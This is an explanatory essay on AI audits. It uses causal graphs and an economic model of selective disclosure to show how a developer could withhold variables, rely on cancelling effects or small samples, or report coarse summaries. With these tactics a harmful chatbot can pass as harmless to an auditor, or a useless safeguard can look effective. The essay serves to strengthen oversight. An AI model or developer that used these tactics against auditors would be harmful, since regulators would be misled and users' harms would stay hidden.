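# Selective disclosure of variables in AI audits and whether a developer's chosen causal story can persuade a regulator

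## What a claim of no harm says, and how a causal graph represents it

In an AI audit, someone from outside the company examines an AI developer's systems, practices and claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the auditor two tasks: checking whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and measuring its systems and practices against relevant standards. The developer builds the system, usually runs it, and keeps the records of its use. The external auditor, a private firm or a non-profit in their proposal, examines the evidence and reports a conclusion. The regulator, a public body, sets minimum requirements for auditors, supervises them and penalises negligent audits. Financial auditing already divides the work in roughly this way.

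The developer usually chooses the data. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice at the end of 2025, participation was voluntary, the terms were mostly set in confidential contracts, and developers could substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Most outside evaluators had only "black-box" access, so they could send the system inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can. Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on four assurance levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out material deception, and the top two levels were not yet feasible.

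Their list of risks that an audit should cover includes emotional dependence on AI systems and the facilitation of self-harm. Harms of this kind occur in users' lives, so an auditor cannot find them by testing the model alone. The evidence has to include records about people, many of which the developer holds.

### A correlation and four explanations for it

A no-harm claim is a developer's claim that using its system does not cause a stated harm, even if the two are correlated. OpenAI made one in court in November 2025, in response to a lawsuit over the death of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine. According to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), the company said the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and pointed to risk factors for self-harm that Raine had said began several years before he used the chatbot. In October 2026, the campaign group Tech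 Justice Law announced three new suits against OpenAI, over another death and over harms to mental health.

A court in such a case has to explain what happened to one person. An auditor more often faces a claim about a whole population of users, as in the running example here. A developer concedes that heavy users of its chatbot are in severe distress more often than light users, but claims that heavy use does not cause the distress.

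The correlation is realistic. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in the spring of 2025. Of those who used AI at least daily, 32.0 percent scored 10 or more on a standard 27-point depression questionnaire, compared with 25.9 percent of everyone else. A score of 10 is the usual threshold for referring someone to treatment, and daily users had about 30 percent higher odds of reaching it. Perlis and colleagues wrote that their results were equally consistent with AI use causing symptoms, symptoms leading people to use AI, or neither.

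If use causes harm, the developer's claim is false. The chatbot might keep people up at night or take the place of friends.

The arrow may also run the other way, with distressed people turning to the chatbot for company or escape. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, describe a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence did not predict worsening mental health. This gives some support to reverse causation, though most of the studies in their review measured participants only once, and they think influence may well run in both directions.

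A common cause would produce the correlation even if neither variable affected the other. For example, someone with a long-standing psychiatric illness may be more likely both to be in distress and to spend evenings with a chatbot. Perlis and colleagues say they could not rule out earlier psychiatric diagnoses as a factor.

Sample selection is the least intuitive explanation. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 users are heavy users, and a tenth of both heavy and light users are in severe distress. One user in ten replies to a survey on AI and wellbeing, except among distressed heavy users, half of whom reply because the subject matters to them. The replies come from 28 heavy users, 10 of them in distress, and 80 light users, 8 of them in distress. Distress therefore appears to affect 36 percent of heavy users and 10 percent of light users, although the two rates are equal in the population.

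Selection can also bias results in the opposite direction. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, imagine a university that admits students either for their ability or for their parents' donations. Even if ability and wealth are unrelated in the population, students with rich parents will be less able on average than their classmates. Similarly, if people could enter a sample through either heavy use or distress, heavy use would look protective in that sample.

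More than one of these explanations can hold at once, and an experiment does not necessarily show which ones do. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, run by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The team randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the team required only five minutes of use a day and let participants decide how much more to use it, so the trial did not randomise time spent, which is the variable that matters for the running case. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

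### Drawing the explanations as graphs

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. A variable is anything recorded for each user, session or event, such as hours of use, age or a harmful outcome. In a dataset, each variable is one column. An arrow from heavy use to distress means that changing someone's use, with everything else held fixed, may change their chance of distress. The graph does not show how large the effect is or whether it is good or bad.

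A causal graph cannot contain loops, but distress and use may each increase the other. The standard way to represent this is to give each variable a date, so that distress in March affects use in April, which affects distress in May.

In a graph, a no-harm claim means that no route along the arrows leads from use to the harm. This is stronger than the absence of a direct arrow. If the chatbot costs people sleep and lost sleep causes distress, the graph has no arrow from use straight to distress, and the product is still harmful. In the notation that Ambuehl and colleagues explain, the claim implies

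P(distress | do(heavy use)) = P(distress | do(light use)),

where "do" means that someone sets the level of use from outside, as an experimenter would. The developer's records directly give only P(distress | heavy use), the share of people in distress among those who happened to be heavy users.

Four terms describe the positions that other variables can occupy.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, such as earlier illness in the graph heavy use ← earlier illness → distress. Comparing only people with the same history of illness removes the correlation the confounder creates.

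A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect, like poor sleep in heavy use → poor sleep → distress. Comparing only people who sleep equally well also removes the correlation between heavy use and distress, but here the correlation exists because heavy use causes distress.

A collider is a variable with two causes, as when heavy use and distress both affect whether someone answers a survey (heavy use → answering the survey ← distress). A collider creates a correlation between its causes only when it is held fixed. An analyst can hold it fixed without noticing, since everyone in a survey dataset has answered the survey.

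A separating set is a set of variables that, once held fixed, removes all correlation between two others. If earlier illness drives both use and distress, and use also causes distress through poor sleep, then holding only illness or only sleep fixed is not enough, but the two together form a separating set. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026), an economic model of how someone can win acceptance for a causal story, gives the exact condition. The set must block every path between the two variables, regardless of which way the arrows point. It blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there, or if the path runs through a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor anything it causes, directly or indirectly.

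A developer who makes the correlation disappear by holding variables fixed has not yet shown that there is no harm. If those variables include poor sleep, the conclusion depends on whether poor sleep is a confounder or a mediator.

### Why the same data fit different graphs

Poor sleep could plausibly occupy any of these positions. Suppose the developer's records contain only heavy use, poor sleep and distress. Among both heavy and light users of the chatbot, 40 percent of poor sleepers and 5 percent of good sleepers are in distress. Half of heavy users and a tenth of light users sleep poorly. Overall, therefore, 22.5 percent of heavy users and 8.5 percent of light users are in distress.

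Three graphs fit these invented numbers perfectly. In a chain, the chatbot keeps people awake and lack of sleep causes distress. In the reversed chain, distress keeps people awake, and people who are awake use the chatbot. In a fork, insomnia with some other cause leads to both chatbot use and distress. Turning a light user into a heavy one raises that person's risk of distress from 8.5 to 22.5 percent in the first graph, but doesn't change it in the other two.

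The algebra is short. Write U for use, S for sleep and D for distress. Each graph breaks the joint distribution of the three variables into a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

- chain: P(U) × P(S | U) × P(D | S)
- reversed chain: P(D) × P(S | D) × P(U | S)
- fork: P(S) × P(U | S) × P(D | S)

Bayes' rule turns any of these products into either of the others. The three graphs therefore allow the same probability distributions, and a larger sample can't distinguish between them.

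In a collider, two variables both affect a third. If heavy use (U) and distress (D) each spoil sleep (S) and have no other connection, the joint probability is P(U) × P(D) × P(S | U, D), so use and distress are independent in the population as a whole. They become correlated only among people who sleep equally well.

| Graph | Does use cause distress? | Use and distress among all users | Use and distress with sleep held fixed |
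|---|---|---|---|
| heavy use → poor sleep → distress | yes | correlated | independent |
| distress → poor sleep → heavy use | no | correlated | independent |
| heavy use ← poor sleep → distress | no | correlated | independent |
| heavy use → poor sleep ← distress | no | independent | correlated |

An auditor with the developer's three columns could therefore rule out the collider but could not use the data to choose among the remaining graphs. In general, two graphs imply the same independencies exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly linked. Verma and Pearl proved this rule in 1990, and Ambuehl and colleagues restate it.

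Dates help, since distress in January cannot result from use in June. But using them makes distress in January a fourth variable, which the developer must have recorded and hand over.

### Withholding, falsifying and closing off the model

A developer that wants to steer an audit could do at least three different things, and they call for different safeguards.

It could falsify data, for instance by lowering the distress scores of heavy users. The remedy is to trace entries back to their source.

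The developer could refuse access to the model, which would prevent the auditor from inspecting its internal workings or its training. That matters a great deal for questions about what a system can do, but less for the running case, since even complete access to the model would not reveal how its users were sleeping.

A company could also disclose selectively, showing the auditor true data on some variables while withholding others. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, the overall frequency of AI use had no association with depressive symptoms. But when the researchers added what the students used AI for, those who used it to search for information had fewer symptoms, and those who used it for chat or companionship had somewhat more. These associations were small and may not be causal. Still, a company that withheld the data on what students used AI for could truthfully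 report that it had found no link between frequency of use and depressive symptoms.

Withholding variables also differs from withholding records, which removes rows from a dataset but leaves every column. The Decoder reports that OpenAI accused the plaintiffs in the Raine case of quoting only selected chats, a complaint about missing records, and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Missing records can create the selection effect described above, but even an auditor who has data on every user can miss a confounder or a mediator if that variable is withheld.

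Burkovskaya and Starkov study selective disclosure of variables. A sender knows the true causal graph, decides which variables to reveal, and proposes a causal story about them. The receiver sees the true joint distribution of the revealed variables, so the sender cannot fake data and there is no sampling error. Their examples come from business schools and labour unions, and they do not discuss AI audits, but the developer in the running case is in much the same position because it picks which columns to disclose and the graph that goes with them. The question is whether those two choices can make a harmful system pass as harmless, and which audit rules would prevent that.

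## What selective disclosure can and cannot prove

Burkovskaya and Starkov changed some of their paper's assumptions and theorem numbers between May and September 2026. The September version keeps the basic set-up described earlier. The sender picks true variables to disclose and proposes a causal graph over them. The graph must be a consistent story, meaning it implies exactly the independencies found in the disclosed data. The receiver accepts or rejects the story according to a fixed rule. The sender's payoff is 1 if the receiver accepts and 0 otherwise, minus an amount that grows with the number of disclosed variables. The sender can also stay silent, in which case nothing is subtracted.

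The rule has two versions. Suppose the sender claims that x causes y. A naive receiver accepts any consistent story in which x causes y, directly or through other variables. A sophisticated receiver accepts only if x causes y in every consistent story over the disclosed variables. Neither receiver considers that a relevant variable might be missing.

The disclosure cost can represent the difficulty of explaining a complicated graph or a wish for secrecy. Because of this cost, a sender with several ways to persuade the receiver picks the one that uses the fewest variables. The model also assumes faithfulness, which means that causal effects never cancel out so exactly that they leave no trace in the data.

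### How a business school proves a false claim

People with an MBA earn more than people without one. In Burkovskaya and Starkov's main example, the degree has no effect on earnings, and earnings have no effect on who takes the degree. Ability and social skills each influence both. Job experience also raises earnings, but has nothing to do with the degree. The true graph therefore contains these paths:

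- MBA ← ability → earnings
- MBA ← social skills → earnings
- experience → earnings

Suppose a business school wants an employee to believe that its degree raises pay. If it discloses only degrees and earnings, the data fit that explanation, but they also fit the reverse, in which higher earnings lead people to get the degree. A naive employee accepts the school's explanation, while a sophisticated one rejects it because high earners may be the people who choose to study.

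So the school also discloses experience. The employee can see that experience and the MBA are independent in the whole population, but correlated among people with the same earnings. The correlation arises because someone who earns a high salary after only two years of work probably has a lot of ability or social skill, and such people are more likely to hold an MBA. But the employee doesn't know about those two variables, and has to explain the pattern using only experience, the MBA and earnings.

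Only one graph fits the disclosed data: MBA → earnings ← experience. If earnings led people to take the degree, experience would raise the chance of an MBA by raising earnings, and the two would be correlated in the whole population, but they aren't. The arrow from MBA to earnings is therefore a compelled link, and the sophisticated employee accepts a false claim even though the data are true.

The employer, who would have to pay for the degree, now tries to change the employee's mind. To remove the correlation between the MBA and earnings, the employer must disclose both common causes, ability and social skills, and the employee must hold both fixed. If the employer discloses only ability, the MBA and earnings are still correlated among people of equal ability because of social skills, so the employee keeps the arrow from the MBA to earnings. With twenty common causes, the employer would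 have to disclose all twenty, while the school would still need only one extra variable.

### Withholding variables can add effects but cannot rule out real ones

The school succeeded by omitting variables, and Lemma 1 sets the limits of that method. In any consistent story over any subset of the variables, two variables are correlated exactly when they are correlated in the true graph, because the receiver can see the correlation in the data and the story has to match it. Two variables with a direct link in the true graph also have one in the story. They stay correlated whatever else the receiver holds fixed, so no selection of variables can contain a separating set for them.

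The converse of that second point is false. For example, the MBA and earnings have no direct link in truth, but a story that omits ability and social skills has to include one.

Under Proposition 1, if x and y are correlated, a sender can persuade a naive receiver that x causes y by disclosing only those two variables and proposing x → y. For example, vaccination rates often rise during an outbreak, and a naive receiver who sees only vaccinations and case numbers will accept that the vaccine causes the disease. If x and y are uncorrelated, the sender cannot persuade anyone.

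Theorem 1 protects the sophisticated receiver against exactly this kind of reversal. If y causes x, no disclosure of true variables can persuade a sophisticated receiver that x causes y. The proof goes roughly as follows:

- Remove the undisclosed variables from the true graph. Where one of them carried an effect, draw an arrow from the cause to the effect. Where one was a common cause, draw a double-headed arrow between the two variables it influenced.
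- The new diagram implies exactly the independencies in the disclosed data.
- Zhang and Spirtes proved in 2005 that, if any ordinary causal graph fits such data, then one of the graphs that fit keeps all the single-headed arrows and replaces each double-headed arrow with an ordinary one.
- That graph contains every true effect among the disclosed variables, including the effect of y on x. Since it has no loops, x does not cause y in it.

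A receiver who checks every consistent story will therefore always find one that contradicts the sender. The May version of the theorem required an extra assumption about the shape of the true graph, but the September proof doesn't need it.

The argument for the theorem also shows that, whatever the sender withholds, at least one causal story consistent with the disclosed data preserves all the real effects. True data therefore cannot make a real effect look impossible, although it can make a false effect look necessary, as in the MBA example.

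### Proving a cause and disproving one

Proposition 2 gives two cheap ways to convince a sophisticated receiver that x causes y.

The business school used one of them, which requires a cause of y that is uncorrelated with x. Burkovskaya and Starkov call this an "obvious cause". It works whenever x and y are correlated and y does not cause x, whether x causes y or a hidden confounder produces the entire correlation.

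The other way requires two variables, v and w, that cause x, are independent of each other, and are related to y only through x. They become correlated when the receiver holds x fixed, so x must be a collider between them (v → x ← w). The arrow between x and y must then point towards y. If it pointed towards x, x would also be a collider between v and y, and v and y would be independent in the population, which they are not.

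Unlike the school's method, this one can't turn a hidden confounder into a false effect. If a confounder c influences both x and y, holding x fixed opens the path v → x ← c → y, so v remains correlated with y and the required pattern is absent. Lemma 16 shows formally that suitable pairs exist only where x and y have no confounder.

When neither method is available, even a true claim can be very hard to prove. Burkovskaya and Starkov construct a graph in which x causes y, but the sender has to disclose n common causes before the link is compelled, and n can be arbitrarily large. Deleting one particular variable from that graph makes proof impossible.

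Showing that there is no link at all between x and y is harder still. By Proposition 3, the sender has to disclose a separating set, which is a set of variables that leaves x and y uncorrelated when the receiver holds them fixed. Without one, every consistent story has an arrow between x and y. A separating set exists exactly when the true graph has no direct link between them, but it may be large.

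Sometimes it is small. In the 1940s an American doctor, Benjamin Sandler, blamed sugar for polio because epidemics came in summer, when children ate more ice cream. Sales of ice cream and Coca-Cola fell substantially in his home town of Asheville. A single confounder, warm weather, explains the correlation, because children also spent more time together in summer, often in swimming pools. This explanation is easier to accept because everyone knows that ice cream does not cause summer. The receiver in the model has no such background knowledge, which matters for audits, as shown below.

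A sender who only needs to rule out one causal direction can do so by disclosing fewer variables. American unions have long cited the correlation between membership and wages as evidence that unions raise wages. DiNardo and Lee compared firms where a vote to unionise narrowly passed with firms where it narrowly failed, and found statistically indistinguishable outcomes. Burkovskaya and Starkov treat the random element in a close vote as an extra variable that affects unionisation and is independent of wages. If unions raised wages, that random element would be correlated with wages too. Disclosing this one variable is therefore enough to refute the unions' claim, without listing the reasons why union members might earn more.

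### Speaking first, and "persuasion by nitpicking"

Burkovskaya and Starkov also consider a receiver who already holds a causal story. When the sender discloses more variables, this receiver keeps the story if at least one graph consistent with the larger dataset preserves all the story's causal relations. Otherwise the receiver discards the whole story and judges the sender's replacement by the usual naive or sophisticated rule.

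No sender can therefore overturn a story that is merely incomplete, because if every effect in it is real, some consistent graph will preserve them all. A sender can refute a false link, often by disclosing a single variable. By Theorem 3, disclosing an independent cause of y is enough to refute a false belief that y causes x.

The order in which people speak can matter a great deal. Burkovskaya and Starkov show this by adding a scholarship lottery to the MBA example. The lottery affects who takes the degree and is independent of earnings. If the employer speaks first and discloses the lottery, the only consistent story is lottery → MBA ← earnings, so the employee concludes that high earners choose to study. This conclusion is also false, but it keeps the employee from believing the school.

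If the school makes the first disclosure, the employer can no longer use the lottery alone. A causal story that includes experience needs an arrow from MBA to earnings, and one that includes the lottery needs the reverse arrow, so no consistent story can include both. The employer has to disclose ability and social skills instead. A truth-seeking agency that went first would disclose those two variables at once, and the school could not then restore its claim by disclosing experience.

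A developer that shapes an audit's scope will usually speak first. Under this model, a critic who responds later may have to disclose far more than the developer did.

"Persuasion by nitpicking" is a way of attacking a naive receiver who is right about the main question and wrong about a detail. Translated into the running example, suppose an auditor correctly believes that heavy chatbot use causes distress, but also believes that paying for a subscription leads people to use the chatbot more. In fact, heavy users are the ones who subscribe:

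- auditor's story: subscription → heavy use → distress
- truth: discount → subscription ← heavy use → distress
- developer's new story: discount → subscription ← heavy use ← distress

The developer discloses who received a discount. Discounts are independent of heavy use but correlated with it among subscribers, so subscription cannot be a cause of use. This refutes only one part of the auditor's causal story, but a naive auditor rejects the whole story. The developer's replacement fits the data equally well, so the auditor accepts it, including its reversed arrow between use and distress, even though the new data provide no evidence about that arrow.

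A sophisticated auditor would reject the replacement because the evidence does not compel the disputed arrow. Nitpicking also fails against a naive auditor if either the auditor's existing data or the variable that exposes the minor mistake settles the main question.

### Other theories of persuasion with models

In the model above, a story either fits the data or does not. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) instead assumes that receivers find a story more compelling the better it explains past data. This limits how much a persuader can change their beliefs, and a small calculation shows why.

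Suppose an auditor gives a product a 50 percent chance of being harmless before seeing its incident log. The developer offers an interpretation, which specifies how probable this log would be if the product were harmless and if it were harmful. The interpretation's fit is the average of the two probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

P(harmless | log) = 0.5 × P(log | harmless) / fit.

Since P(log | harmless) is at most 1, the auditor's confidence that the product is harmless is at most 0.5 / fit. An interpretation with a fit of 0.5 could make the auditor certain. If the developer needs a fit of 0.8 to beat a rival interpretation, the auditor's confidence cannot exceed 62.5 percent. With a perfect fit, the log was certain to look like this whether or not the product is harmless, so the auditor's confidence stays at 50 percent.

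Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition between persuaders tends to cancel the data's effect on beliefs. They think people who know the true model are easiest to mislead when it explains the data poorly, because a rival model that fits better is then easy to find. Burkovskaya and Starkov note that in this theory the last speaker has the advantage, because each new persuader can offer a slightly better fit. In their own model, a refuted causal link can never return, and the first speaker has the advantage.

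*Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss, 2019) examines how large an effect an analyst can produce by fitting a misleading causal graph to true data, a question neither theory addresses.

Suppose the strictness of a safeguard and users' wellbeing are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A developer adds them, divides by √2 and calls the result a "healthy-use score", which has a correlation of about 0.71 with each of them. The developer then proposes the chain safeguard → score → wellbeing and estimates each arrow by regression. The fitted chain implies a correlation of 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5 between safeguard and wellbeing, although the true correlation is zero. With nine carefully weighted scores in a row, the implied correlation rises to 0.88, and more scores bring it closer to 1.

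Even Burkovskaya and Starkov's naive receiver would reject this chain, because it implies a correlation that is absent from the data. An auditor who bases the calculation on the developer's graph without checking the independencies it implies is therefore easier to fool than the naive receiver.

### How people judge causal stories in experiments

Real auditors may not follow any of these rules exactly. Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, tested how people choose between two causal stories when they can look at data. In each round, two advisers recommended different investments. Each adviser had a causal model of the same four variables. The subjects could open any of 18 charts showing how those variables were correlated, but nobody told them how to connect a causal model with a correlation.

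About three fifths of the subjects reliably rejected models that contradicted the data, even when the contradiction appeared only with a third variable held fixed. Another fifth noticed contradictions only in simple correlations. The remaining fifth did not use the data consistently. Tripling the stakes did not change these results.

These are good results for people with little training in statistics, but the task was easier than an audit. The subjects could see every relevant variable, and in each of the main rounds the data ruled out one of the two models. In a few extra rounds both models were wrong, and the subjects tended to choose the one with fewer contradictions. Choosing that way would be risky in an audit, where the developer controls which contradictions are visible.

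When Ambuehl and Thysen took away the data, two thirds of subjects cautiously chose the adviser whose recommendation had the better worst case. One third chose the adviser who promised the most, and that share fell to a tenth when the screen showed more directly what each choice would pay. The caution resembles sophisticated acceptance, because Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that their sophisticated receiver behaves like someone who acts only if the action pays off under every consistent story.

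Aina and Schneider (2026) report less encouraging experiments in *Weighting Competing Models*. They gave people a signal, two conflicting accounts of how it had arisen, and the correct prediction under each account. An ideal reasoner would weight the predictions by how likely each account was. Only 8 percent of the stated beliefs followed this weighting, while a third put all the weight on the account that fitted best. Some participants saw the same pair of accounts with different signals, and in half of these cases their belief moved in the same direction whichever signal they saw. Conflicting accounts can therefore make people more confident even when the evidence should have made them less confident.

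Barron and Fries studied persuasion directly in an experiment where advisers proposed narratives to investors. The investors found a narrative convincing when it fitted the objective information well. Barron and Fries also tested several policies to protect the investors and concluded that narrative persuasion is difficult to protect against.

A developer could also benefit from the habit of "explaining away", which Ambuehl and colleagues describe in their survey. People who learn of one plausible cause give less weight to others, so a developer that points to a user's earlier illness may weaken suspicion of its product. In the MBA example, however, disclosing one of the two common causes left the case for the suspected link intact.

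None of these experiments tested whether people notice that a variable is missing. Burkovskaya and Starkov also say that no one has established whether people choose causal stories by how well the stories fit the data or by whether the data rule out the alternatives.

### No-harm claims in an audit

Suppose the chatbot does cause distress. The developer can easily mislead a naive auditor who starts without a causal story. The developer discloses accurate data on hours of use and distress, says that distressed people turn to the chatbot, and passes the audit.

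Within the model's assumptions, a developer cannot use selective disclosure to prove a harmful system harmless to a sophisticated auditor, who insists on ruling out every other causal story. Whichever columns the developer discloses, at least one story consistent with them will still have use of the system causing distress.

Refusing to accept a no-harm claim is different from finding harm. If a regulator must prove harm before it can act, a developer can benefit from disclosing so little that the audit is inconclusive. Refusing the claim is therefore a useful protection only where the developer bears the burden of proof.

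That burden can be hard for an innocent developer to meet. Suppose use and distress are correlated only because loneliness, unemployment, poor sleep and earlier illness influence both. If the developer discloses only three of the four, perhaps because it never recorded the other, the correlation remains and the auditor still has to draw an arrow between them.

Disclosing even a single confounder may not be enough to show that a chatbot is harmless. Suppose poor sleep is the only common cause of use and distress, and the developer discloses it. This removes the direct arrow between use and distress but, as in the earlier sleep example, the same data fit a harmful chain in which chatbot use causes poor sleep and poor sleep causes distress. The developer must still show that use does not cause poor sleep.

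The developer could show that the causal arrow runs from poor sleep to chatbot use by disclosing two independent causes of poor sleep, such as street noise and a snoring partner, if they are related to use only through sleep. The reasoning is the same as in Proposition 2. The developer therefore has to disclose three extra variables to deal with one confounder.

The method from the union example may be much easier. Suppose the developer gave some users a free month at random, and these users spent more time with the chatbot but were no more distressed than the others. If use caused distress, the free month would have raised distress too. The only causal story over these three variables that fits the data is free month → heavy use ← distress. If the correlation between heavy use and distress comes from a common cause, the arrow from distress to heavy use is wrong, but the conclusion that use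 doesn't cause distress is still correct.

Burkovskaya and Starkov give a similar example about social media. A politician believes that recommendation algorithms polarise people and wants to regulate them. The example assumes that polarised users instead train the algorithm through their clicks. The platform can show this by disclosing a design feature that changes what users see, along with data from an internal experiment. The argument works because the feature is independent of polarisation. If the algorithm did polarise people, no feature that changed its recommendations could be independent of polarisation.

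### The danger in "our safeguard reduces harm"

Developers also make the opposite kind of claim, that an effect exists, such as "Our safeguard reduces harm." A sophisticated auditor has much less protection against these claims, because the business school's method works just as well for a useless safeguard.

Suppose a chatbot has an optional limit on late-night use, and the limit has no effect on distress. Half of the users are cautious people, and 80 percent of them switch the limit on, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Cautious users have a 5 percent risk of distress, compared with 20 percent for other users. One user in five has recently lost a job, which adds 20 percentage points to anyone's risk. Job loss is equally common among cautious and other users, whether or not they use the limit.

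The developer withholds caution and discloses the other three variables. The auditor sees these rates of distress:

| | Limit on | Limit off |
|---|---|---|
| No recent job loss | 8% | 17% |
| Recent job loss | 28% | 37% |
| All users | 12% | 21% |

The 9-point gap is the same with or without job loss, which looks reassuring. The developer then points out that job loss is equally common with the limit on and off, at 20 percent, but that among distressed users, 47 percent of those with the limit on have lost a job, compared with 35 percent of those with it off. So the limit and job loss are independent overall but correlated once distress is held fixed.

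That leaves only one consistent causal story over these three variables: limit → distress ← job loss. Distress can't be making people switch the limit off, because job loss would then be correlated with the limit. A sophisticated auditor therefore has to accept that the limit affects distress, and the data suggest that it lowers the risk by 9 points. But if the developer switched the limit on for everybody, distress would remain at 16.5 percent, the current average.

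The auditor's mistake is to assume that the three columns include every relevant variable. An algorithm that allows for hidden causes would leave open whether this arrow reflects a real effect or a confounder. An extra variable like job loss is also easy to find, since many things affect people's distress and have nothing to do with their settings.

An auditor can ask the developer for the two-cause proof instead. Suppose some users received a random reminder about the limit, and some had phones that displayed the setting more prominently. If the limit works and there is no confounder, these two variables will be related to distress only through the limit. In the invented example, they would fail this test. Among users with the limit on, those who got no reminder are more likely to be cautious, and so less likely to be distressed. Reminders and distress would therefore be correlated among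 these users, even though the limit has no effect on distress.

The developer has no reason to volunteer this proof when job loss alone is enough. It also has little reason to disclose how the safeguard is supposed to work. Under an assumption about the shape of the true graph, the cheapest successful disclosure always links cause and effect directly, because leaving out any mediator would lower the sender's cost (Theorem 2). An auditor who wants to see the mechanism, such as whether users with the limit sleep more, will have to request those data.

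The table below applies the model to both kinds of claim, assuming that the two variables are correlated and that the auditor starts without a causal story.

| Developer's claim | Truth | Naive auditor | Sophisticated auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use does not cause distress | Use causes distress | Accepts a false claim | Never accepts |
| Use does not cause distress | Distress causes use | Accepts a true claim | Accepts if the developer has suitable variables, such as one cause of use that is independent of distress |
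| Use does not cause distress | Only common causes link them | Accepts a true claim | Accepts after seeing a cause of use that is independent of distress, or every common cause plus enough to settle the arrows |
| The safeguard reduces distress | It does | Accepts a true claim | Accepts if one or two suitable variables exist; otherwise proof may take many variables or be impossible |
| The safeguard reduces distress | Distress determines who uses the safeguard | Accepts a false claim | Never accepts |
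| The safeguard reduces distress | Only common causes link them | Accepts a false claim | Can accept a false claim after seeing one cause of distress that is independent of the safeguard |

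## How a harm can stay hidden from a careful auditor

In Burkovskaya and Starkov's model, a sophisticated auditor never accepts a false no-harm claim, because a real effect leaves a correlation that no choice of variables can remove. This holds only if effects never cancel out, the auditor sees data on the entire population, each variable is reported in full detail, every entry is true, and nobody is missing from the records. Audits rarely meet all these conditions. When one fails, the correlation between use and harm can vanish from the disclosed data. If use and harm then look independent, no causal story consistent with the data includes an effect of one on the other, so the auditor has to accept the no-harm claim.

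### Effects that cancel out

Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's users are minors, and minors and adults are equally likely to be heavy users. Heavy use triples the risk of severe distress for minors but lowers it for adults.

| | Share of users | Risk with light use | Risk with heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 20% | 2% | 6% |
| Adults | 80% | 3% | 2% |
| All users | 100% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The bottom row is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 for light use and 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 for heavy use, and both equal 2.8. A developer that withholds age can therefore give the auditor accurate data in which use and distress are unrelated. Yet if a million light users became heavy users, 8,000 more minors and 8,000 fewer adults would be in severe distress.

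The model excludes this case by assuming faithfulness. The false claim passes only because the developer does not disclose age. If age were disclosed, the auditor would see that use is unrelated to age and, overall, to distress, but is related to distress among people of the same age. No causal graph implies exactly that pattern, so the auditor would have no consistent story to accept.

Effects can also cancel within one person, for instance if a chatbot relieves loneliness but reduces sleep. If the two effects balance exactly, that person is no more distressed than before, so the developer could fairly call the product harmless for them. An average effect of zero is much harder to defend when the product helps adults and harms children.

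With limited data, an approximate cancellation can hide a harm almost as well as an exact one. The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, is true but doesn't address this problem. If heavy use raised minors' risk to 6.5 percent instead of 6, the overall rates would be 2.8 and 2.9 percent. An auditor would need about 435,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, but about 310 minors in each group would be enough to detect the effect on minors.

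### Rare harms and small samples

Burkovskaya and Starkov acknowledge that their model leaves out sampling error, and they expect imperfect data to have mixed effects. A sender would find it harder to prove its own story to a sophisticated receiver, but might find it easier to make the receiver abandon a story it already believes. When a developer claims that its product does no harm, small samples mostly favour the developer, because a study too small to detect harm can look just like a study of a harmless product.

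A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Suppose heavy use doubles the rate of some serious harm from 1 to 2 cases per 10,000 people. With the conventional 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Here n is about 235,000. Even a study of that size would expect only about 24 cases among light users and 47 among heavy users.

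The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI described earlier had 981 participants. At the higher of these rates, the expected number of cases among them was 0.2. Yet in a product with 100 million heavy users, the doubling would mean 10,000 more people seriously harmed.

A clean record also doesn't rule out a rare harm. If a developer discloses data on 10,000 randomly chosen heavy users and none of them came to harm, the auditor can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only harm rates above about 3 per 10,000. If the true rate were 3 per 10,000, a sample of that size would still show no harm about one time in twenty.

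Holding other variables fixed can weaken the test further, especially if those variables nearly determine who is a heavy user, because few comparable light users then remain. A developer might report that the correlation "was no longer significant" after adjustment, when the adjustment had mainly made the estimate less precise. A developer that can search over many analyses without committing to one in advance has even more room to hide a harm.

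The auditor should therefore use a confidence interval to see how large an effect the data cannot rule out, as well as checking whether the difference was significant. It should also ask for data on all users, because a company that logs all its users' activity has no statistical reason to submit a sample of 10,000. For harms that the company does not record, such as suicide attempts, it may truly not have enough data.

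### Coarse measures and the screen-time dispute

In the model, the sender discloses either all of a variable or none of it, but a real developer can disclose a summary. Suppose a chatbot raises 98 percent of users' wellbeing by half a point on a 100-point scale and lowers the other 2 percent's by 24.5 points, leaving the average unchanged. An auditor with every user's score would see the damage at the bottom of the scale, but one with only the group averages would see no change.

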